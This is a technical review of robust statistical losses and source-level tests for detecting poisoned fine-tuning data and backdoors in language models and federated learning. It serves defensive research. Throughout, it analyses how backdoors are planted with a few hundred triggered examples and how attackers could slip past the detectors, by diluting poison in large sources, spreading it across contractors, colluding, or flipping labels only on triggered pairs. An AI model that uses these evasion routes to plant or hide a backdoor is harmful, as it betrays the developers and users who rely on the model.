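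They also tried three real datasets, on aircraft-wing noise, concrete strength and Boston house prices, without adding any errors. The best β was 0.3 or 0.5 and cut the prediction error by 16% to 22% relative to least squares. However, their score ignores the largest 20% of prediction errors, so it favours a method that fits difficult examples poorly. More relevant to detection, plots of rRNet's residuals clearly showed outliers that were hidden in the least-squares residuals. These networks had only 8 to 21 hidden units.

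### Image classifiers and random label errors

In a companion paper, *rSDNet*, Jana and Ghosh (2026) extend the classification loss with a second parameter, λ, where λ = 0 gives the density power divergence. They recommend a β of at most 0.1 with λ between −1 and −0.5. These settings discount unlikely labels more than the same β would with λ = 0, because the weight on the observed label becomes p_y raised to the power β − λ(1−β). For the recommended settings this power is between 0.5 and 1, so a label with probability 0.01 has a weight between 0.1 and 0.01.

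The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with 10% to 50% of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones. Cross-entropy got steadily worse as the noise increased. rSDNet, with a small β and a negative λ, was competitive on all three datasets. Generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7 kept 83% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with half the labels wrong, but reached only 56% on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 68% for cross-entropy. rSDNet can also reduce accuracy on clean data. At β = 0.1 and λ = −1, it scored 85% on clean Fashion-MNIST, compared with 89% for cross-entropy.

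Jana and Ghosh also bound how much label noise can raise the loss on clean data. For ten labels, 20% noise and λ = 0, their formula gives 2.24 at β = 0.1 and 0.38 at β = 0.5. Part of this improvement is a change of scale, since the range of possible losses on one example also shrinks, from 11 to 3. More importantly, the bound assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong and that each wrong label is equally likely to replace it, whereas a poisoner would choose which labels to change and what to change them to.

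### Networks without a unique best parameter

A neural network has no single true parameter value, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions. Classical proofs that an estimate converges to one true value therefore don't apply. In *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026) instead prove that the estimate converges to the set of parameters that give the correct probabilities. Their proof requires that the examples be independent draws from one distribution, that the network's output vary continuously with its parameters, and that the parameters lie in a closed and bounded region. They check the continuity condition and a related bound on the loss for several architectures, including the transformers used in language models.

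They present the theorem as a result about robust losses but write it out for ordinary log-likelihood with two classes. The argument should also work for the density power divergence, whose loss is continuous and, for positive β, bounded. Their second theorem, about the training algorithm, is less well supported because its proof requires every step to lower the loss, which Adam does not guarantee on random batches.

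They also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify text. The robust loss scored 58.5% on a test of recognising emotions and 58.7% on biomedical questions, against 57.3% and 56.0% for cross-entropy. They planted no errors in this text, so the results show only that the loss can train such a model. Several other robust losses failed to train it at all. On a dataset of skin images, training with the robust loss often failed at λ = −0.8, and the network predicted the most common class every time. Majumdar and colleagues got their best results with λ at −0.4 or above, outside the range that Jana and Ghosh recommend, so good settings may differ between networks.

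### Weights for text

A classifier chooses one label from a short list, whereas a language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of 200 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a likelihood of 2^−200. Even at β = 0.1, its weight is 2^−20, about one in a million. An answer half as long, with equally probable tokens, would count about a thousand times as much. A few short answers would therefore determine the fit, much as a few central examples do in high dimensions. The sum over all possible answers also has far too many terms to compute.

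The natural solution is to treat each token as an example with its own distribution, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss at each position is then the classifier loss, with the vocabulary as the set of labels. This adds little computation because training already produces all those probabilities. At β = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.93, regardless of the answer's length.

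*Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (Li and Dong, 2026) addresses a similar problem in image generators that turn noise into a picture over many steps. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the whole sequence splits into a sum over steps, but the robust divergences Li and Dong wanted to use don't, so they applied them to each step separately. With 30% of the training images contaminated, their best loss improved a standard image quality score from 93.0 to 77.5 (lower is better). This is some evidence that weighting step by step can work, although they did not use the density power divergence.

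Alternatively, one can weight each whole answer by its likelihood raised to the power β/T, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. This normalises the weight for length, because it equals the geometric mean of the token probabilities, raised to the power β. A single weight per answer is convenient for ranking examples, but the method is no longer the minimum density power divergence estimator and is no longer guaranteed to give correct probabilities on clean data.

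The choice between weighting by token and weighting by whole answer matters most when only a few tokens are harmful. Suppose a 200-token answer contains code in which 199 tokens have probability 0.5 and one, which turns off a security check, has probability 0.01. At β = 0.5, weighting by token gives the dangerous token a weight of 0.10 and the others 0.71. The length-normalised weight of the whole answer is 0.70, barely below the 0.71 it would have if the dangerous token were as probable as the others. But weighting by token also discounts honest names, figures and technical terms, which may be what the developer wants the model to learn.

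### Memorised poison regains its weight

The weights depend on the model, which changes as it trains. If the model learns a poisoned example, that example's probability rises, and so does its weight.

A flexible enough network should learn the poison completely. Jana and Ghosh prove that the loss is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the data, so with a poisoned pool it is smallest at the poisoned probabilities. When a trigger appears only in poisoned examples, the bad response follows it every time, so the best fit at any β includes the backdoor. The estimate of a normal mean resisted a cluster at 10 because one bell curve cannot fit both the cluster and the honest data, but a large network can.

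Discounting can still delay this. For example, the trigger in a two-label model might have its own parameter, the log-odds of the bad response, which no honest example affects. At β = 0.5, plain gradient descent would then take about 2.2 times as long as with cross-entropy to raise the probability of the bad response from 0.01 to 0.5. It would take about 5 times as long starting from 0.001, and about 90 times as long starting from one in a million. An attacker who writes plausible responses therefore loses little time. Adam may shorten the delay further, because it scales up small gradients.

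Stopping training early is a common defence against ordinary label errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that networks learn clean patterns before they memorise wrong labels. It also cites evidence that LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, limits memorisation. But random errors are hard to learn because they lack the kind of pattern a backdoor has. The network may therefore learn a backdoor early, and a small set of parameters may be enough to store it.

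The paper's own experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, with no robust loss. GPT-2's accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.7% with 20% of sentiment labels flipped, but dropped to 75.5% with 40% flipped. The accuracy of Qwen2, with half a billion parameters, fell from 94.4% to 90.7% with 20% flipped and to 57.7% with 40%. Models can tolerate a fair amount of random noise without a robust loss. The review cites a finding that BERT handles artificial noise but does much worse with realistic errors that depend on the input.

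Weights from the end of training can therefore be misleading for detection, because a memorised poisoned example may have a weight close to 1. It is safer to record weights early in training, or to score each example with a model that has not trained on it.

### Hölder-DPO and mislabelled preferences

The closest application to language models is *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025). (The first author is not the Fujisawa of the γ-divergence.) It presents Hölder-DPO, a method for preference data, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Some of these labels are wrong, and Hölder-DPO is designed to find them and learn from the rest.

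It builds on direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each response, DPO takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a fixed reference model. It subtracts the figure for the rejected response from the figure for the preferred one and multiplies the difference by a constant to get g. The quantity

s = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

is then the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, and DPO minimises the average of −log s. Each pair has just one label with two possible values, so there is no product of 200 probabilities to make every weight vanish.

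Hölder-DPO replaces this loss with

−(1+β)·(1/n)·Σ sᵢ^β + β·(1/n)·Σ sᵢ^(1+β)

This is the density power divergence objective multiplied by β, except that it keeps only the recorded label's term from the exact sum over both possible labels, s^(1+β) + (1−s)^(1+β). Fujisawa and colleagues list their coarse approximation of the divergence as a limitation.

Suppose someone has flipped the label on a pair where one response is clearly better. For a well-trained model, s is close to zero. DPO weights the pair by 1 − s, which is then near its maximum, so the pair's influence is bounded but doesn't fade. Hölder-DPO multiplies this influence by s^β, so it provably goes to zero as the flip becomes more blatant, provided that the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly. This is called the redescending property. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO and four variants, including two designed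 to be robust, lack it.

The main experiments use β = 2, well above the range that statisticians usually consider. At that value, the loss on a pair and the loss on the same pair with its label reversed always add up to −1. Flipping a random share ε of the labels therefore multiplies the expected loss by 1 − 2ε and adds a constant, which doesn't move the minimum as long as ε is below one half. This may explain much of the method's success against random flips, but it offers no protection if an adversary chooses which pairs to flip.

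To estimate how many labels are wrong, the method uses the scaling factor c from Kanamori and Fujisawa's enlarged models. With the normalisation that Fujisawa and colleagues use, the estimated share of clean pairs simplifies to

(mean of s^β)·(mean of s) / (mean of s^(1+β))

If s is 1 for every clean pair and 0 for every flipped pair, this gives the exact share of clean pairs. The method then sorts the pairs by s and flags the lowest ones, up to the estimated number of errors.

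The estimate assumes that flipped pairs have s close to zero and that clean pairs have similar values of s. A dataset with no errors might have half obvious pairs, with s = 1, and half toss-ups, with s = 0.5. At β = 2 the formula would give a clean share of 83%, so the method would wrongly flag 17% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, GPT2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO produced better reviews than DPO and the robust variants at every noise level. Its estimate of the share of flipped labels was accurate up to 20%, then levelled off as more were flipped. The table shows the results with 40% flipped; the last column can be calculated from the two before it.

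| β | Estimated share flipped | Flags that were correct | Flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

At β = 2, nearly all the method's flags were correct, but it missed about 1,800 of the 4,000 flipped pairs. At β = 6, it missed only about 570 but raised about 690 false alarms. β = 2 is probably the better setting for accusing a contributor, and β = 6 for cleaning the data.

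Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a dataset of 42,500 training examples of helpful and harmless dialogue, with models of 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. This test was probably easier than it looks because GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses, so writing style alone may reveal a flipped pair. Tests on larger models measured only the quality of the responses. On a multilingual dataset with 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 judged a 12-billion-parameter model's responses better than the dataset's own 65% of the time after training with Hölder-DPO and 60% of the time after training with DPO.

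Fujisawa and colleagues also applied the method to Anthropic's original HH dataset without flipping any labels. It estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, in line with earlier reports of inconsistent labels. Removing the flagged pairs improved results with every training method they tried, so many of those pairs were evidently bad for training. But when they read the flagged examples, they found many harmful requests where both responses gave information and neither was clearly right. A contributor who specialised in such prompts would get many flags without having done anything wrong.

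All the planted errors in these experiments were random flips, and Fujisawa and colleagues spread them over the whole dataset instead of concentrating them in one source. An adversary could instead flip only the pairs whose prompts contain a trigger. With no correctly labelled pairs containing that trigger to counteract them, training could raise s towards 1 on the flipped pairs, and the method would then rank them among the cleanest in the dataset.

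## From weights on examples to a verdict on a source

A low weight means only that an example is improbable under the fitted model. Every honest source contains some improbable examples, so flagging a source as poisoned requires a score for the whole source and a threshold that honest sources rarely cross. One option is to fit a single robust model to the pooled data and average the weights of each source's examples (the average-weight test). Another is to fit a separate model to each source and look for outliers among the N resulting models (the source-estimate test). Nobody appears to have published a trial of the average-weight test on language-model fine-tuning data, so the case for it relies on calculations. The source-estimate test has a track record in federated learning, but mostly for training a good model rather than identifying the poisoned source.

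### The average-weight test

The inputs are the pooled data with each example tagged by source, a model, a value of β, and how much risk of a false accusation the developer will accept.

1. Fit the model to the pool with the minimum density power divergence estimator.
2. Compute the weight of each example, scaled to be 1 at the centre.
3. Average the weights within each source.
4. Subtract the average weight of clean data, and divide by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of clean weights divided by √m.
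5. Flag each source whose average is too many standard errors below the clean average.

The output is a list of flagged sources. In the twenty-source example at β = 0.5, clean weights have an average of 0.816 and a standard deviation of 0.201, so the standard error for a source of 500 is 0.009. Suppose the corrupt source places 25 of its examples at 3σ, where the weight is 0.105. Its average falls by

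(25/500) × (0.816 − 0.105) = 0.036

which is about 4 standard errors.

The number of tests determines whether that is enough. If the developer flags any source in the lowest 5% of what chance would produce, each honest source has a 5% risk of being flagged, and the risk that at least one of 20 is flagged is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the risk for each honest source to 0.25% and puts the threshold at 2.8 standard errors. The corrupt source is then flagged about 88% of the time, or about half the time if it has 18 poisoned examples instead of 25.

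The same average also estimates how much of the source is bad. Dividing the source's average of 0.781 by the clean average of 0.816 gives a clean share of 95.6%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The true share is 95%.

### What the average misses

Averaging weights discards some of the evidence. A weight cannot go below zero, so moving the 25 examples from 3σ to 1,000σ raises the signal only from 4.0 to 4.5 standard errors. A single example at 1,000σ lowers the average by less than a fifth of a standard error, although it would be obvious in a plot of the data.

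Counting low weights works better against distant poison. An honest source of 500 examples has about 1.5 with a weight below 0.11, and the chance of seven or more is about 0.1%. A threshold of seven would therefore easily catch the 25 poisoned examples, and often as few as six. But the count depends on the far tail of the distribution, where models are least reliable. If honest scores had the same standard deviation but followed a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, around four in ten honest sources would reach seven. Estimating the expected count from the other sources is safer than using a formula.

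Differences between honest sources are a problem for the average too. An honest vendor whose scores are 7.5% more spread out than everyone else's has an average weight 0.02 lower. If honest averages typically vary by that much, the 25 poisoned examples lower the corrupt source's average by only 1.6 standard deviations. This variation doesn't shrink as m grows, so collecting more data doesn't help. The corrupt source would have to poison about 8% of its examples to reach the threshold, however large it was.

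Poisoned examples can regain their weight once a neural network has memorised them. To prevent this, the developer can split the sources into five groups and score each group with a model fitted to the other four. This takes five fits instead of one for each source.

### Dilution

Even if honest sources are identical, a large source can hide more poison than a small one. With k poisoned examples at 3σ, the average falls in proportion to k/m, while the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The signal is therefore

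3.54 × k/√m

standard errors. A source with a hundred times as much data can hide ten times as many poisoned examples.

An attacker doesn't need ten times as many poisoned examples when the dataset is ten times as large. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, three for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents. At every scale, 250 poisoned documents were enough. Each had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They also ran fine-tuning experiments with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German passed an attack success rate of 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. In the curve they fitted to these results, the required number grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm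 of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

The table shows the signal, in standard errors, when the poison sits at 3σ and all comes from one source.

| Examples in the source | 90 poisoned | 250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 2.8, an attacker who needs 90 examples has an even chance of escaping detection in a source of about 13,000, and one who needs 250 has the same chance in a source of about 100,000. Counting low weights works in larger sources. In a source of a million, 250 extra low weights are 4.6 standard deviations above the expected count. But that signal also shrinks as k/√m, so the same attack can still escape in a large enough source. These figures assume poison at 3σ, and an attacker who stays closer to the clean data loses much less weight.

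The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs can also change. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 sixteenfold, it fell from 90 to 20, few enough to hide in a source of about 600 examples. The language-switching backdoor was much weaker after further training on 50 to 100 examples in which the model answered German questions in English. A developer can use this repair without identifying the poisoned source, but has to know what the backdoor does.

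A better defence against dilution is to divide the data more finely. Suppose each of 20 vendors supplies 100,000 examples, written by 200 contractors with 500 each, and one contractor wrote all 250 poisoned examples. The signal is 2.8 standard errors when testing vendors and about 40 when testing contractors. The threshold for 4,000 tests is only 4.2, so multiple testing weakens detection much less than dilution does. However, an intruder with access to the vendor's files could spread the 250 examples evenly over its contractors, at one or two each, and then no contractor would stand out.

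### The source-estimate test

The inputs for this test are the N separate datasets, a training procedure and a value of β.

1. Train an ordinary, non-robust model on each source, starting from the same base model.
2. Treat the N estimates as the data, and find their centre with the minimum density power divergence estimator, starting from the median.
3. Give each source the weight exp(−βd²/2), where d is its distance from the centre in standard errors.
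4. Flag each source whose weight is below a threshold.

The output is a combined estimate, a weight for every source and a list of flagged sources. An estimate can be off in either direction, so the threshold for flagging a source when there are 20 is 3.0 standard errors, or a weight of 0.10 at β = 0.5. The 25 examples at 3σ move their source's mean by 0.15, or 3.4 standard errors, so the source gets a weight of 0.06 and is flagged.

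In step 1, the fit within each source has to be sensitive to poison, because using the robust estimator there as well would hide the corrupt source. At β = 0.5, a robust fit to that source discounts the 25 poisoned examples so heavily that its estimate moves by only about 0.6 standard errors.

The two tests detect different kinds of poison. The table gives the signals in standard errors for a source of 500.

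| What the corrupt source sends | Average-weight test (threshold 2.8) | Source-estimate test (threshold 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 examples at 3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 13 examples at 3 and 12 at −3 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| All 500 examples shifted up by 0.3 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Poisoned examples that pull in opposite directions cancel out in a source's mean but still affect its weights. If every example is shifted slightly, each one looks ordinary, but the shifts add up in the mean. A developer could test both the weights and the mean, which would double the number of comparisons. Dilution also weakens the source-estimate test, because its signal for poison at 3σ is 3k/√m.

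### Downweighting whole clients in federated learning

Federated learning needs something like the source-estimate test, because the server never receives the clients' examples. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), for instance, it receives only the change in each client's parameters after a few training steps. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) assumes that Byzantine clients, which may send the server anything, know the whole system and work together. An attacker who can only supply data to a laboratory has less power than these clients.

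The closest match to the algorithm above is the γ-mean in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning by Minimum γ-Divergence Estimation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2022). It treats the clients' updates as draws from a normal distribution and gives each client a weight of exp(−γd²/2), so it downweights whole clients. For neural networks, the paper recommends the simple γ-mean, which fixes the spread at 1. Because the spread is known, this version is the same as the estimator of Basu and colleagues, applied to clients instead of examples. Every client counts equally before these weights are applied, because a Byzantine client could lie about how much data it has.

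In one set of simulations, Li and colleagues used 200 clients, 10% of which sent updates shifted by 100 in every coordinate. The γ-mean had a lower error than the coordinate-by-coordinate median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean. They set γ to 2/p for updates with p coordinates. This avoids the collapse in efficiency that a fixed γ causes in many dimensions, but it makes the weights insensitive to changes confined to a few coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, a client that is off by 10 standard deviations in one of them loses about 10% of its weight. Honest clients' weights have a standard deviation of about 4.5%, so this client's weight is only about 2.2 standard deviations below normal.

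In further tests on image classifiers, with two bad clients out of 20, the simple γ-mean kept 96% accuracy on handwritten digits, the same as without an attack, while the ordinary mean failed. With one bad client out of nine, the simple γ-mean classified 83% of chest X-rays correctly, against 56% for the coordinate-by-coordinate median. Training collapsed with the ordinary mean and the geometric median.

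These attacks were crude. The bad clients sent random numbers centred on 5 for every parameter, which poisoned text would be unlikely to produce in any amount. In the image experiments γ was 0.5, so an update at distance 1 from the centre would keep 78% of its weight. Li and colleagues say they don't yet understand how to choose γ for a neural network, and they leave convincing fake examples to future work. They judged the method by the final model's accuracy and did not report whether the weights would have identified the bad clients.

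The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, collapses even though *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) shows that it withstands corruption in up to half the devices. That guarantee bounds the error, but the error need not be small. A distant client always pulls on the geometric median, and the effect may add up over a long training run.

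Their system also shows that a fit can be robust without identifying the bad devices. To protect privacy, a cryptographic protocol reveals only weighted averages to the server, never a device's update or its weight. The server can compute the geometric median from a few of these averages, with about three times the usual communication. A laboratory that holds the data itself can inspect each source's update and weight directly.

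Some aggregation rules also need to know how many clients are bad. Li and colleagues' trimmed mean dropped the top and bottom 10% of values in each coordinate. Its error grew slowly until 10% of the clients were bad, then about as fast as the ordinary mean's. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that setting a rule to tolerate too few bad clients can make training diverge from any starting point and at any constant step size. When all clients draw from the same distribution, the rule in Zhao, Yu and Wan's *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* doesn't need the precise number of bad clients and allows for clients with unequal amounts of data.

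Distance between parameters may not be the right measure for language models. In *Fed-FA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues study backdoors in federated language models. They describe excluding clients by parameter distance as a heuristic, and instead model the divergence between the clients' data. Discrepancy filtering also avoids using parameters, by comparing the losses of models on different sources.

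### Downweighting examples within a client

A recent method uses the γ-divergence in federated learning for a different purpose. Akimaru and Tanioka (2026), in *Robust and Sparse Personalized Federated Learning via γ-Divergence*, fit a separate linear regression for each client. One penalty pulls the clients' coefficients towards each other where they are similar, and another pushes unimportant coefficients to zero. Example i on a client gets the weight

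f(yᵢ)^γ / Σ f(yₖ)^γ

where f(yᵢ) is the density of its output under that client's model, and the sum runs over the same client's examples. The method therefore downweights examples within a client, not whole clients.

These weights cannot identify a client with poisoned data. They add up to 1 on every client, so the average weight on a client with 50 examples is 0.02 whether its data is clean or poisoned. Each client's loss also counts equally in the total. A client whose data was consistently poisoned would get a model that fits that data, so its examples would look normal under the model. The clients also compute the weights themselves and send only their coefficients to the server, so the server never sees the weights.

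The method works well for its intended purpose. In simulations with 10 clients and 50 examples each, Akimaru and Tanioka replaced 20% of the errors on every client with errors centred 10 standard deviations from zero. With the better of two penalties, the method's error in the coefficients rose from 0.024 to 0.037, compared with a rise from 0.17 to 1.02 when each client fitted a γ-divergence model separately. The advantage was smaller with 20 clients of 100 examples each, where contamination raised the method's error from 0.014 to 0.126. On crime data from ten US counties, with no planted errors, the method's prediction error was 0.30, compared with 0.38 for an earlier method based on the Huber loss.

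Every simulated client was equally contaminated, so α was 100% and no client could be singled out as the contaminated one. A developer who holds the pooled data could adapt the weights for detection by fitting one shared model and not dividing by each client's total. This would restore the weights used in the average-weight test.

### Removing one source at a time

A more direct approach is to train without a source and see whether the model improves. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed this in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), and believed it was the first defence to filter poison by origin. Their method trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on all of it except one source, then compares their accuracy on a trusted test set. If the model trained without the source is more accurate, the method discards that source permanently before testing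 the next. This takes about one retraining per source, whereas older methods needed at least one per example.

If there is no trusted test set, half of each source's data is used for training and half for evaluation. A suspected source's examples must then be removed from the evaluation set as well as the training set, or they will make the source look harmless. Baracaldo and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier whose true decision boundary was at 0. Poison had moved the boundary to 2.84, and removing the poison from training brought it back to −0.20. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation set still contained the attacker's wrong labels. When those were also removed, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

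They tested the version with a trusted set on simulated devices. When 20% of the devices were bad and each device sent 10 examples, the defence raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, compared with 90% for a model trained only on the good data. But with 50 examples per device and 10% of devices bad, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 83%. One likely reason is that the rule flags any source whose removal improves the score, however slightly, and removing an honest source will often improve the score a little by chance. A margin based on the number of sources, as in the average-weight test, would reduce these false positives.

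Backdoors are a more serious obstacle. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed an adversary who wants to reduce the model's overall accuracy, but a backdoor leaves accuracy intact and can even seem to improve it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and another on 1,000 clean examples. The poisoned model answered 75% of a set of easy science questions correctly and the clean model 50%, possibly because the poisoned model's training data was more varied. A developer who compared the two models on this test would have kept the poisoned data.

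Collusion also defeats the method. If 250 poisoned examples are enough to install a backdoor and two sources each send 250, removing either source leaves the backdoor in place, so neither looks poisoned. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to future work. They also suggested training on trusted data alone and then adding one source at a time, which would help here. Each colluding source would then install the backdoor by itself, though the developer would still need a test prompt that triggers it.

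## Comparing whole sources with one another

A developer can also compare the sources' datasets directly, by looking for a model that does much better on one source than on another. This approach has guarantees if the honest sources are alike and fewer than half of all sources are corrupt. But real vendors differ from one another, and the guarantees cover only average performance on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor leaves intact.

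### What a merged pool hides

Konstantinov and colleagues prove a limit on learners that merge their sources and ignore where each example came from. When a fraction α of the sources is corrupt, an adversary can push the error of any such learner above

α/(8(1−α))

with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however much data there is. This happens for a suitably chosen distribution of clean data, even though one of the available models is perfect on it.

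The proof uses one common input and one rare one. In the twenty-source example, α is 5% and the rare input makes up 2.6% of the clean data, so the 19 honest sources contain about 250 correctly labeled copies of it. The corrupt source has 500 examples, so it can send 250 copies with the wrong label and fill the rest with ordinary examples. The labels on the rare input are then evenly split in the merged pool. The pool would look the same if the other label were the true one, so no algorithm can do better than guess the label from the pool. Ten times as much data would not help, because the corrupt source would also have ten times as many examples.

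A robust loss doesn't solve this problem. On the rare input, the best fit under the density power divergence gives each label a probability of 50%, so at β = 0.5 the right and wrong labels have the same weight, 0.71. Downweighting works by giving less weight to minority labels, and neither label is in the minority here.

The origin tags break the tie by showing that each honest source has about 13 copies of the rare input, all with the same label, while a single source has 250 copies with the opposite label. The theorem therefore limits training on an untagged pool, but not tests that use the tags afterwards. The average-weight test would give the corrupt source an average of 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the honest ones. However, an honest specialist with 250 correctly labelled copies would also score about 0.85 if the adversary kept the labels evenly split. Comparing the sources' labels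 instead of their weights avoids mistaking that specialist for a corrupt source.

### The discrepancy filter

Konstantinov and colleagues propose a method that keeps the sources separate. It relies on the discrepancy between two sources, which is the largest difference between a model's average loss on one source and its average loss on the other, over all models in a class. The inputs are the N datasets, the class of models and a threshold.

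1. For each pair of sources, find the model whose average losses on the two differ most, and record the difference.
2. Trust every source whose discrepancy is below the threshold for at least half of the other sources.
3. Merge the trusted sources and train an ordinary model on them.

The threshold is 2s(m), where s(n) is the largest gap that chance is likely to produce, for any model in the class, between the average loss on n clean examples and the true average loss. Each honest source's average loss is within s(m) of the true average, so the average losses of two honest sources differ by at most 2s(m).

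If more than half of the sources are honest, every honest source is close to enough other honest sources to pass. A corrupt source passes only if it is close to at least half of the others, and at least one of those must be honest because fewer than half of all sources are corrupt. For every model in the class, the average loss on a corrupt source that passes is therefore within 2s(m) of the average loss on an honest source, and so within 3s(m) of the true expected loss. If most sources were corrupt, they could pass by resembling one another.

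With k honest sources, the average loss on the trusted data is therefore off by at most s(km) + 3α·s(m). Picking the model that looks best on this data can double the error, so the trained model is worse than the best in the class by at most

2·s(km) + 6α·s(m)

In many settings s(n) shrinks like 1/√n, so the excess error is of order 1/√(km) + α/√m. The first term is the usual error when learning from all the clean data, and the second is the additional error from corruption. The method can be used without knowing α.

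Suppose s(n) is exactly 1/√n in the twenty-source example. With one corrupt source, the bound is 0.034. A contributor who trained only on their own 500 clean examples would have a bound of 0.089, so honest contributors still gain by pooling their data. With nine corrupt sources, the bound rises to 0.148, and an honest contributor would get a better guarantee by training alone.

These figures are for a fixed-set adversary. Against a flexible-set adversary, who sees the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, the term that corruption adds to the bound rises to α^(1/4)/√m, although Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this is an artefact of their proof.

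They also prove that no method can eliminate the error that corrupt sources cause. For any learner, including one that uses the tags, an adversary can push the error above α/(8m) with a probability of more than 1 in 20. If the fraction of corrupt sources stays the same, lowering this limit requires larger sources, not more of them. If every chat user contributes a single conversation, m is 1 and the limit is α/8, so the tags offer little protection.

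The filter is less sensitive than the tests based on weights or means. In the twenty-source example, we can treat each model as a cut-off that gives a loss of 1 to scores above it and 0 to the rest. The discrepancy between two sources is then the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between their shares of scores above the cut-off. Two honest sources with 500 scores each typically differ by about 0.05. Twenty sources form 190 pairs, and a threshold of 0.134 gives about a 5% chance that any honest pair exceeds it.

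A source with all its examples at 10 has a discrepancy of nearly 1 from every honest source. But 25 examples at 3 add only 0.05 to a source's discrepancy, so the filter accepts the source. The average-weight test would detect it about 88% of the time. The corrupt source would need about 67 examples at 3, or 13% of its data, to reach the filter's threshold. The filter is less sensitive partly because it compares two noisy samples, while the average-weight test assumes that the clean distribution is known.

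Computing a discrepancy is also difficult, because it means searching all the models in a class. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, approximate it for binary classification by reversing all the labels in one of the two datasets and training a single classifier on both. If the classifier fits the combined data well, it predicts one source's original labels well and the other's badly, so the discrepancy is large.

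They use linear classifiers, which can't fit arbitrary labels on large datasets. A large language model could memorise the reversed labels, and then every pair of sources would have a discrepancy close to the maximum, even if both were honest. A developer would have to compare the sources with a much simpler class of models than the one being trained.

### Poison that is harmless on average

A source that passes the filter may still be manipulated. Konstantinov and colleagues say that a trusted source may contain manipulations too small to do harm, but they use "harm" to mean a higher average loss.

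A rare-trigger backdoor can fall within this gap. If losses lie between 0 and 1, poisoning a share q of a source's examples changes any model's average loss on that source by at most q. A more powerful class of models doesn't raise this limit. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor. In a source of 100,000 examples, that many would change the discrepancy by at most 0.0025. Even with the simple cut-off rules, the threshold for 20 sources of that size is about 0.0095, and changing the discrepancy by that much would take more than 900 poisoned examples.

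The theorem still holds in this case, but its guarantee covers only the average loss on clean data, where the trigger almost never appears. A model can meet the guarantee and still carry out the attacker's instructions whenever someone types the trigger.

### Training a discriminator to separate the sources

Yu and Fang (2026), in *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*, use a single model to look for differences among all the sources at once, instead of comparing them in pairs. They assume that the clients, which are the sources here, follow the training procedure honestly but that an attacker has altered the data of a fraction α of them. They focus mainly on cases with many sources, each with too few examples for poisoning to be detected from that source alone.

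The method first trains a discriminator, a model whose average output should differ as much as possible between sources. It then lowers the weight of sources far from the majority and repeats both steps. Finally, it trains the target model on the weighted sum of the sources' losses. The weights are fixed before this final training starts, so a poisoned source's weight cannot rise again as the target model memorises the poisoned data.

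In the example with the rare input, the discriminator might learn to output 1 for the rare input with the wrong label and 0 for everything else. Its average output would be 0.5 on the corrupt source and 0 on the others, so the variance between sources would be about 0.012. A rule that splits clean data in half has a variance of only 0.0005 by chance between sources of 500 examples each.

A small backdoor is much harder to find this way. If 25 of the corrupt source's 500 examples contain a trigger, a rule that detects the trigger has a variance of only about 0.0001. A discriminator trained to maximise variance would instead learn the meaningless rule that splits the data in half, and could flag honest sources. The trigger rule has the larger variance only if more than about 50 of the corrupt source's examples contain the trigger.

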